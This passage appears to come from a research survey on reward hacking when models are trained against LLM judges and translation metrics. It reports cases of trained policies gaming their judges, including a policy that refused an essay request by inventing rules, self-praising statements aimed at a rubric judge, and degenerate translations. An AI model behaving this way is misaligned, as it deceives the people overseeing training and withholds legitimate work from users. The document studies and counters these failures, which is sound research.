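In this experiment the gold judge stopped being a good substitute for the truth. Training with reasoning judges succeeded by the gold judge's scores, but the policy gave no essay to a user who asked for one. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's mistakes along with its reasoning, so the policy could satisfy both judges in the same way. The policy learned this kind of manipulation with only 8 billion parameters, although Gao and colleagues had thought their own models were too weak to do so.

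Reasoning judges don't always keep the gold score rising. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a fine-tuned reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the later policy's answer to the earlier one's only about 15% of the time. With a reasoning judge that wasn't fine-tuned, the policy's gold rating peaked lower, at 542, but at step 460 it was higher than the first policy's, so fine-tuning the judge helped only if policy training stopped early enough.

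### Agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. The table compares this agreement with what happened in training.

| Training judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Gold scores | 87.8 | Collapses |
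| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Gold scores, gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Collapses |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold scores only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Gold scores only | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, brief reasoning | Gold scores and reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning | Gold scores and reasoning | 86.0 | Intermediate |
| 4B, long reasoning | Gold scores and reasoning | 85.9 | High |
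| 8B, long reasoning | Gold scores and reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Higher agreement did not mean better policies. Two of the 8B judges had the same agreement, 86.0, but the one that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning led to better gold scores.

The 738 answers came from various existing LLMs that had not been trained against these judges, so they probably included few or no refusals based on invented rules.

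A high gold score here doesn't mean that a judge is safe to train on, because at least the Llama policy earned its score by deception. The comparison is better evidence of which judges share the gold judge's errors than of which recognise good answers.

### Which errors a policy finds

A judge can have an error that training never exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that a faulty output is reinforced only if the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. Tests of the judge alone measure only whether it rewards the output. Among 174,760 answers from an untrained policy, the study found 19 that fit any of 14 known hacking patterns, or about one in 9,200.

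GRPO can strongly reinforce such a rare success. Suppose a judge gives rewards of 0 or 1 and the policy produces eight answers to a hard question. If the only rewarded answer is one that exploits the judge, its advantage is √7, or 2.65. On an easy question, where six correct answers are also rewarded, the exploiting answer's advantage is 0.38. The exploit is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly on the question that the policy can't answer properly.

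Some of these tricks are crude. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of instruction following, the policy misled the rubric judge by adding statements that its response met every requirement. Adding two criteria to check for such text solved the problem. Liu and colleagues had a similar warning in their prompt, but it didn't stop the invented rules.

Policies often exploit a judge without tricks such as praising their own answers or giving the judge instructions. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies on school mathematics problems with LLM judges that had no special training for the task. The policies easily exploited the judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which a search for such tricks would not catch.

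### Translations that score well whatever the source

Reward hacking occurred in machine translation before LLM judges became common rewards. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformer models by minimum risk training, using a different metric as the reward each time. The table shows how the English to German scores had changed when the reward metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

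| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT had almost stopped translating. It produced the same clumsy German hotel review, praising the location and the staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a nearly identical review another 386 times. BLEURT doesn't use the source text, and it gave this review a high score against any reference. The score was 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was the letter "a", and 0.83 when it was an unrelated sentence.

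Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which was 6.58 bits for this model and 11.55 bits for the human references. The model's outputs were as varied as if it had used about 96 translations equally often, whereas the human references had a different translation for every sentence in the test set.

They trace the review to the translation data, which contained many hotel reviews and so made such sentences easy for the model to produce. BLEURT's training may have made it less likely to give them low scores. A German-to-English model trained with BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability another language model assigns to it, learned to repeat the name of a holiday island.

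Training on BLEURT caused no such collapse for translation into English, or when Yang, Cheng and colleagues later used BLEURT as the reward for translation from English. Their model may never have sampled a sentence of this kind, though they also used a different training method.

The collapse also shows the danger of choosing the final model by its reward. Yan and colleagues kept the version with the highest BLEURT score, reached after 5,750 steps, and that version wrote hotel reviews. When they gave the ordinary likelihood loss 40% or 60% of the weight, the other metrics no longer fell. Wang and colleagues gave it 30% in their experiments with distilled evaluators, which may be one reason the human ratings there showed no obvious hacking.

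Similar failures still occur with larger models. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a policy earned a higher reward for semantic similarity by producing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues designed their reward to prevent copied and wrong-language translations, among other faults.

The first two rows of the table help show what a fall in BLEU means. With COMET as the reward, BLEU fell by 15% while BLEURT and COMET rose, which would fit freer wording. With BLEURT as the reward, every metric except BLEURT collapsed.

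### Rubrics that the judge misapplies

A rubric lets researchers trace reward hacking to individual criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with one judge deciding which criteria each answer met. They tested a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b.

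A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served in place of a single gold judge. The panel agreed with expert graders about as well as experts usually agree with one another. On medical answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria and gpt-oss-120b 4.8%. On science answers, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%.

To follow hacking during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compare versions of the policy 25 steps apart and look only at criteria for which the training judge has begun to give credit. The exploitation rate at step *t* is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

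$$E_t=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sum runs over every criterion *k* for every test question, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the criterion's weight. *N*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the credit is new, and *J*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Each is 0 otherwise.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With gpt-oss-120b, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, showed the same pattern as the 7B policy.

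The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 20 new criteria in every interval. If correct new credits drop from 30 to 10 because the policy has little left to learn, that share rises from 40% to 67%.

HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, gives firmer evidence of harm. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

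The 53,447 mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it matched the answer too loosely, as if any mention of alcohol met a criterion requiring a warning against it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. Training therefore seems to have multiplied weaknesses both judges already had.

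Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The policy writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in view, and they compare the per-token probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The answers are less probable without it, but the gap narrows as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In each run, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when to stop training.

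### Rubrics that leave out what matters

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model and the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. When given the rubric, the panel chose the trained policy's answer for 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same three models chose the untrained model's answer for 78.4%.

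They also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained policy's answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depends on whether the claims are true or whether the answer avoids something undesirable. Rubric writers can easily list what a good medical answer should mention, but they can't list every false or irrelevant statement it might add.

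During training, the share of content criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Weighted by importance in the rubric, the gain was about 13 points and the loss was less than 0.2, so the decline in correctness and avoidance had almost no effect on the reward.

A stronger judge reduced this problem too. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with gpt-oss-120b as the judge and by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with gpt-oss-120b and by 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini. But even in the best case, the science policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers only 37.6% of the time when it judged without a rubric.

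All of these quality ratings come from LLMs, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They also did not retrain a policy with more weight on correctness and avoidance, so the rubrics' imbalance is a likely but unproven cause of the decline.

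## When the evaluator shares the reward's errors

A policy that exploits its training judge may also score well with a judge that was not used in training. For example, GPT-4.1 gave high scores to the policy that refused requests by inventing rules. A second judge's score is evidence of better text only to the extent that its errors are independent of the reward's. The simple model of judge errors from an earlier section can show how much this matters.

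### What a second judge adds

Let the training judge's score be *J*<sub>1</sub> = *Q* + *E*<sub>1</sub>, as before, and the second judge's be *J*<sub>2</sub> = *Q* + *E*<sub>2</sub>. The two errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, and both are independent of quality. The covariance of the two scores is then 1 + ρσ², so outputs with a training score of *j* get an average second score of

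$$\mathbb{E}[J_2\mid J_1=j]=\frac{1+\rho\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,j$$

With σ = 1, the best of 16 outputs has an average training score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. The second judge gives it an average score of about 1.25 + 1.25ρ.

| Correlation of errors ρ | True quality | Second judge's score | Share of that score due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 33% |
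| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 44% |

In the last row, the second judge seems to confirm 90% of the gain in reward, although only half of it is real.

The second judge's score can rise while quality falls. Suppose training lowers quality by 1 and raises the training judge's error by 3, so the reward rises by 2. If the second judge's error rises by ρ times as much, its score changes by 3ρ − 1. That score falls by 1 when ρ is 0, but rises by 0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and by 1.4 when ρ is 0.8.

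A larger test set averages out random errors but not shared ones, so it doesn't solve this. A much noisier scorer can be more useful if its errors are independent of the training judge's. If its error were three times as large but ρ = 0, its average over 1,000 inputs would estimate the true quality with a standard error of about 0.1, while the judge with ρ = 0.8 would remain 1.00 too high on any number of inputs. A panel doesn't remove this bias if every member's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the training judge's, since its average is also 2.25.

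Agreement between two judges can't show whether they are right. In this model, a correlation of 0.75 between their scores could come from errors with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, or from smaller, independent errors with σ² = 1/3. Gehrmann found a likely case of shared error in the experiment on whether summaries are attributable to their source articles. The LLMs matched the human label on 70–74% of summaries. Two models with that accuracy would agree about 60% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time. Both were therefore wrong on roughly 22% of the summaries, compared with 8% for independent mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels, since the raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

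### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared errors is using the same model for the reward and the evaluation, as when ChatGPT labelled the CSEM evaluator's training data and then graded the results. Training data can also connect models that look separate. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies judges that grade "student" models trained on another LLM's output. The judge and that LLM may be the same model, one may inherit from the other, or they may belong to the same family. The paper reports that judges favour the students related to them, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases. Because GRRM learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels, a Gemini judge would be a poor check on a translator trained with GRRM.

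Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own output, is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own text a high score may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures it against three gold judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that the style of the answers and the judge's own later training both affect it. The gold judges may share some of the same preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly, and others that link self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge.

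In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten LLMs judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so the judges had no prose style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the author's name from a judge therefore removes the bias from labels, but it can't remove a preference for familiar prose, which this experiment excluded by design.

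Self-preference could affect real systems, such as the WMT26 entry described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each produced eight translations of every text. Gemini 3.5 Flash then chose the best from each set and decided between the two winners, one of which was its own.

Judges can also share a sensitivity to length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Length is a reasonable basis for judging verbosity, but the same sensitivity could distort ratings of quality. That may have happened in the earlier experiment where GPT-4 favored answers of about 700 words and people did not. According to the paper, using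 several judges or reversing the order of the texts doesn't remove biases that all the judges share.

Even judges from different developers can make similar errors. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, examined translations on which five automatic scorers disagreed strongly, and recorded which scorer ranked each one highest and which lowest. One of the two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, ranked a translation highest while the other ranked it lowest about 9,600 times, fewer than for any other pair and compared with about 22,100 times for Command A and xCOMET. The two LLM judges used the same prompt, which may explain part of their similarity.

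A faulty reference can mislead very different metrics in the same way. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) introduced seven types of error into reference translations and tested eight metrics. None of the metrics detected wrong names, which reversed up to 8 of the 36 pairwise rankings among nine translation systems. Using several of these metrics together would not have exposed the problem. WMT planned to use corrected or automatically selected machine translations as references in 2026, which could add to the problem. If the selection process resembles the reward, a reference-based score will share some of the reward's errors.

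### Metric interference in translation

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for evaluating a system with the same metric used to develop it, or with a related one. They tested two forms of it on translation between English and German and between English and Chinese.

The first experiment used metrics to select training data. Gemma 2B was trained on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. For English to Chinese, all three filters improved most scores, including BLEU, which rose from 21.7 with random data to between 23.1 and 26.2. But on each metric, the best-scoring model was the one trained on data selected by that metric. The scores therefore support filtering in general but don't show which filter is best.

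In the second, the translation model Tower-v2-7B produced 20 candidates for each text, and minimum Bayes risk decoding chose one of them, using a metric to measure similarity. The table compares the English-to-Chinese results with those from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Metric that chose the output | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX |
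|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET-22 | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |

Selecting translations with COMET-22 improved scores on COMETKiwi and MetricX but worsened them on BLEURT and BLEU. In the other three translation directions, such selection improved scores on all the learned metrics. Selecting by BLEU did not improve BLEU scores, although Pombal and colleagues say that systems optimised for a metric score higher on it.

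The same thing happened with LLM judges. For Chinese-to-English translation, choosing outputs with Prometheus 2 raised their Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, and choosing them with a second judge, InstructScore, raised their InstructScore from −6.07 to −4.86. In both cases the other judge's score also rose slightly, while COMET and chrF fell. Someone who checked the gain only with the other LLM judge would therefore have seen an improvement and missed the decline on the other two kinds of metric.

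Comparisons of individual translations show how selecting by COMET distorts its scores. When Pombal and colleagues compared Tower's 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When they compared greedy decoding with selection by COMET, the metrics agreed on about 63%, and on another 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Selection by BLEURT distorted COMET's scores similarly, but less.

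Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that part of this could be real improvement that chrF misses, so they repeated the comparison with human ratings from WMT24. Translations chosen by COMET again had higher COMET scores than their human ratings would predict, based on systems that had not used COMET. Selecting translations by a metric can still improve them, but by less than the scores suggest. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, human evaluation favoured several methods that optimise COMET over the baseline, despite a worrying gap between overlap metrics and learned metrics.

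Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations from systems that did not use COMET. The prediction replaces the actual COMET score for systems that did use it. The other metrics may share some of COMET's errors, but the method relies on these being smaller and partly cancelling out.

The correction helped only a little. On WMT24 comparisons involving Tower-v2, MintAdjust agreed with human rankings at a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. Among the strongest systems, the scores were 0.685 and 0.678. MetricX, which was not used to choose Tower's outputs, did no better than COMET on either comparison (0.822 and 0.652). A version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866, but Pombal and colleagues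 found this variant using the same test data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

### First place in the automatic ranking

At WMT24, the automatic ranking placed Tower-v2 with COMET selection first in every language pair, but human raters did not. A year later, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first automatically in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated, but it had the highest human score of any machine system in only one of those 15, English to Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall winner of the human evaluation.

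| English into | Shy's human score | Place among machine systems | Highest machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean (MQM) | −2.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 2 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 4 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 7 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 12 (tied) | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the rewards may explain the difference. Shy trained with GRPO on scores from xCOMET-XXL and from DeepSeek-V3, which used the GEMBA prompt for judging translations. The automatic ranking combined a smaller xCOMET, two other learned metrics, and GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using a GEMBA prompt. These evaluators were different models from the ones that produced the rewards, but closely related to them.

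The rewards can't be the whole explanation. For Maasai, the automatic ranking used only the overlap metric chrF++, and Shy still came first, while human raters ranked it sixth, counting the human reference. A version of Shy without reinforcement learning would have isolated the effect, but none took part. In *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Zheng, Li and colleagues also describe an earlier training phase on translations from several leading LLMs, which could also have raised its scores from LLM judges. Shy was still a strong system. It was the best constrained entry in ten language pairs and beat GPT-4.1 in Russian.

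Automatic and human scores disagree most clearly for Egyptian Arabic. The four systems with the best automatic scores all had human scores below 4 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 and Command A, with much worse automatic scores, reached 77 and 74. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that quality estimation metrics would probably miss.

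The 2025 automatic scores also determined which systems people would rate, usually 18 per language pair. A system that the metrics undervalued might never have reached a human rater. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system in 2026, with no preselection by automatic metrics.

### Two research communities

Translation researchers have documented such failures for years, but papers on reward models seldom cite their work. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total. In papers on reward models, almost 40% of citations went to other work on reward models. Gehrmann identified fields by keywords in titles and abstracts, so the figures are approximate.

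This separation has practical drawbacks. The RewardBench-M paper concluded that the benchmark's harder translations called for more sophisticated methods, but it had not tested a translation metric. COMETKiwi, which is one, beat GPT-4o on that benchmark for English to Chinese. It also beat GPT-4o for English to German, by 68% to 61%, but lost for German to English, by 59% to 71%.

Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods and test new scorers on each other's benchmarks, but not merge. If everyone used the same few scorers for both training and evaluation, fewer independent checks would remain.

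### Reading the pattern of scores

The table gives a plausible explanation for each combination of changes after training, assuming that the changes are larger than chance.

| BLEU | Held-out judge | Human rating | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Better text that is also closer to the references |
| Down | Up | Up | Better text in different words |
| Up | Down | Up | Better text, with an error or style preference in the held-out judge |
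| Down | Down | Up | Better text that both scorers undervalue, or raters who missed errors in fluent text |
| Up | Up | Down | Familiar wording that hides faults, or poor references |
| Down | Up | Down | An error that the held-out judge shares with the reward |
| Up | Down | Down | Reference wording without the reference's meaning or fluency |
| Down | Down | Down | General damage, such as output in the wrong language |

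Many studies have no human ratings. In those studies, if BLEU falls while the held-out judge's score rises, the text may be better but worded differently from the reference, or the held-out judge may share an error with the reward judge. Researchers can narrow this down by checking for missing content, wrong names and changed numbers.

Human ratings also contain errors. A researcher who re-examined some of the WMT25 Serbian translations found that annotators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong. When all annotators for a language pair rated the same texts, the correlation between their ratings was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for Chinese. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that different rating procedures rank the same systems differently. A rating of overall quality and a count of accuracy errors may therefore lead to different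 conclusions about the same training run.

### Designing a test that can fail

Researchers should choose held-out judges before training. These judges should come from different model families than the training judge, any model that labelled its data, and any model whose outputs trained the generator. The evaluators should also include at least one learned metric, because LLM judges tend to make similar mistakes. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) follows part of this design. It uses one COMETKiwi model only to select translations, evaluates them with five other metrics, all reference-based, and adds human ratings for English to Japanese.

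An independent scorer is still inadequate if it can hardly tell good translations from bad ones. Wu and colleagues sampled eight WMT25 translations of each text and compared scorers' rankings with human ratings. The best learned metric reached a Kendall's τ of only 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian, while the best pairwise LLM judges reached 0.23 and 0.31. Reversing the order of two translations changed the verdict of Gemini 3.5 Flash in 10–14% of pairs and that of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in 45–51%. Evaluations should therefore give a held-out judge every pair in both orders, without the systems' names.

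Developers can estimate shared error before they rely on a judge. Both judges score a few hundred outputs, and two people separately rate each output on the same scale as the judges. Developers then subtract the first person's rating from the training judge's score and the second person's rating from the held-out judge's score. If the two people's mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the covariance of these differences equals the covariance of the judges' errors, ρσ² in the model above. Using one person's ratings for both differences would make the judges' errors look more alike than they are. The outputs should include some from late in training, when the policy may exploit new errors.

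A sudden fall in an overlap metric such as BLEU, especially with a change in length, is a reason to read the outputs, even if every judge's score is rising. Simple rules can check for failures that metrics often miss: the wrong language or variety, text copied from the source, the same output for different inputs, and missing names, numbers or negations. These rules also need testing. The WMT25 organisers' language detector mistook Serbian in Latin script for Croatian or Bosnian, though it recognised the same text in Cyrillic.

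Human raters should compare the trained and untrained systems on the same inputs, in random order and without knowing which is which. For translation, they must also read the source to notice omissions. If the difference between the two systems' ratings on the same input has a standard deviation of 1, about 780 inputs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1. Raters can look at extra cases where BLEU and the judges disagree, but the estimate of average quality must come from a random sample.

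Developers should report all the scores for several checkpoints, not just the last. In the simple model, the held-out judge's gain is a fixed share of the gain in reward. If that share falls during training, the policy is probably exploiting errors that the held-out judge doesn't make. A steady share is weaker evidence of real improvement, because errors common to both judges can keep it high. Human ratings of an early, a middle and a late checkpoint can reveal a decline that both judges miss. If developers use a held-out judge to choose the final checkpoint, they need another evaluator for the reported result, because the choice will favour checkpoints that this judge overrates.

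## Rewards that are harder to exploit

Held-out evaluators can detect when a policy is exploiting its reward, but they don't prevent it. In the experiments described earlier, KL penalties, rubrics and larger judges at best delayed the decline in quality. Newer methods add checks to the reward, retrain the scorer as the policy changes, show the judge criticism of each output, or stop training sooner. Each works against only some errors.

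### Closing known holes in a translation metric

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues needed a reference-free reward because they wanted to train translation models for languages with few reference translations. They chose the 2024 version of MetricX, which scores translations from −25 to 0. For an English sentence about gymnastics that should have been translated into Chinese, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to an English paraphrase and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with invented content. MQM deducts 5 points for one major error, so MetricX penalized each of these failures less than that.

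A model with 0.5 billion parameters exploited MetricX in another way, by writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX can read a reference placed after the translation in the same input, so the second copy apparently served as a reference for the first. Larger models did not do this.

WALAR, the reward that Liu, Ouyang and colleagues designed, adds a language check and a measure of word coverage:

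$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ \text{MetricX}+20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To calculate *F*<sub>1</sub>, an embedding model represents every token of the source and the translation as a vector. A program then pairs tokens whose vectors are similar enough in both directions. With *A* pairs, *m* source tokens and *n* translation tokens, precision is *A*/*n*, recall is *A*/*m*, and

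$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2A}{m+n}$$

Suppose a 20-token sentence has a 20-token translation with 18 pairs. *F*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9, which adds 18 points to the reward. If the translator drops a clause, losing six tokens and six pairs, the bonus falls to 14.1. If it instead keeps everything but adds ten invented tokens, the bonus falls to 14.4.

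Source words copied into the translation would match themselves perfectly and raise *F*<sub>1</sub>, so a second language-identification program finds and masks passages in the wrong language before the calculation.

The coverage bonus gives every word the same weight. If the nine words of the drug label each have a counterpart in the source, leaving out "not" lowers *F*<sub>1</sub> from 1 to 0.94 and the bonus by 1.2 points, little more than the penalty for a minor error under MQM. The reward still depends on MetricX to detect the reversed meaning.

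### What WALAR improved

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on untranslated news text in 22 languages, using 250 sentences per language direction. They tested the models on 1,414 directions. In the table, spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces from a fixed multilingual tokeniser. For supervised training, they used the translation with the highest WALAR reward among 32 samples.

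| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3-8B | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| LLaMAX3-8B, supervised on the best of 32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| LLaMAX3-8B, WALAR | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 | 54.06 | −11.79 |
| Qwen3-8B, WALAR | 14.25 | 57.90 | −10.42 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 | 63.16 | −8.32 |
| TranslateGemma-4B, WALAR | 16.97 | 66.14 | −6.75 |
| NLLB-200, 1.3B | 24.32 | 71.24 | −4.84 |

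All three measures improved for all three models. For LLaMAX3, supervised training on selected translations achieved 70% of the spBLEU gain but only 36% of the xCOMET gain. NLLB-200, a much smaller model built only for translation, still had the highest spBLEU score, so the paper's claim to outperform other systems applies only to general LLMs of similar size.

MetricX supplied the reward, so the improvement in MetricX scores is weak evidence of better translation, even though the evaluation also gave MetricX a reference translation. xCOMET is a separate model but shares some of MetricX's weaknesses. Gemini 3 Flash, a held-out judge, gives better evidence. Its average score for LLaMAX3 rose from 57.25 to 67.03.

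Part of that rise comes from the language check. The evaluation gave the minimum score to any output in the wrong language, and it identified languages using the same program as the reward did. The share of wrong-language outputs fell from 7.67% to 4.44%. If those shares apply to the outputs that Gemini scored and the minimum score is 0, the average for outputs in the correct language rose from 62.0 to 70.1, so most of the gain has another cause.

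An ablation shows what the two checks contribute by removing parts of the method. The scores below are averages over translation into and out of the seven main test languages.

| Reward for LLaMAX3-8B | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 | 67.6 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
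| WALAR | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| References | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

With MetricX alone as the reward, the model almost stopped translating into the requested language. Adding the language check fixed this, and xCOMET reached its highest value, but spBLEU stayed below its level before training. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues say that WALAR did best on both metrics, but in their results the version without word alignment scored slightly higher on xCOMET. They attribute that version's low spBLEU score to padding, and its outputs were 27% longer than the references. But the untrained model's outputs were even longer, so average length can't fully explain the fall in spBLEU.

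The size of WALAR's xCOMET gain is also uncertain. The untrained model scores 65.0 in the main results and 67.6 in the ablation, so the gain is either 6.4 or 3.7 points.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues chose a weight of 20 for word alignment because it gave the highest spBLEU on the validation set, 19.71. They relied on spBLEU because they feared that training had inflated the neural metrics. The choice meant accepting an xCOMET score of 72.53, below the best score of 73.99 at a weight of 5. Raising the weight from 0 to 5 had increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 18.32. At 25, spBLEU dropped to 16.66 and the other metrics also worsened. Choosing the weight by spBLEU was sensible, but it makes spBLEU a slightly less independent measure of the result.

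Human annotators compared translations from WALAR and the untrained LLaMAX3, shown in no fixed order, for two language directions. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's translations in 42% of cases, judged 34% equal, and preferred the untrained model's in the remaining 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. These results support the gain over the untrained model, but they can't settle the disagreement in the ablation because the annotators didn't compare WALAR with the version that had only the language check.

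WALAR works because its designers knew which flaws in the reward to fix. The next policy may exploit a flaw that neither language identification nor word alignment can detect.

### Retraining the reward model

A fixed reward model can become less reliable as the policy changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *RIVAL* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. Their first reward model learned to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of the untrained Qwen model, and did so in 99.5% of pairs. Yet the translator trained with it began to add content that was not in the source. Its reward kept rising, while the gap between its translations and the better ones, as judged by GPT-4o, first narrowed and then widened.

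The high accuracy was misleading because the two sets of translations were easy to tell apart. The reward model could succeed by recognising patterns typical of each system, and it had not been trained on the translator's later outputs.

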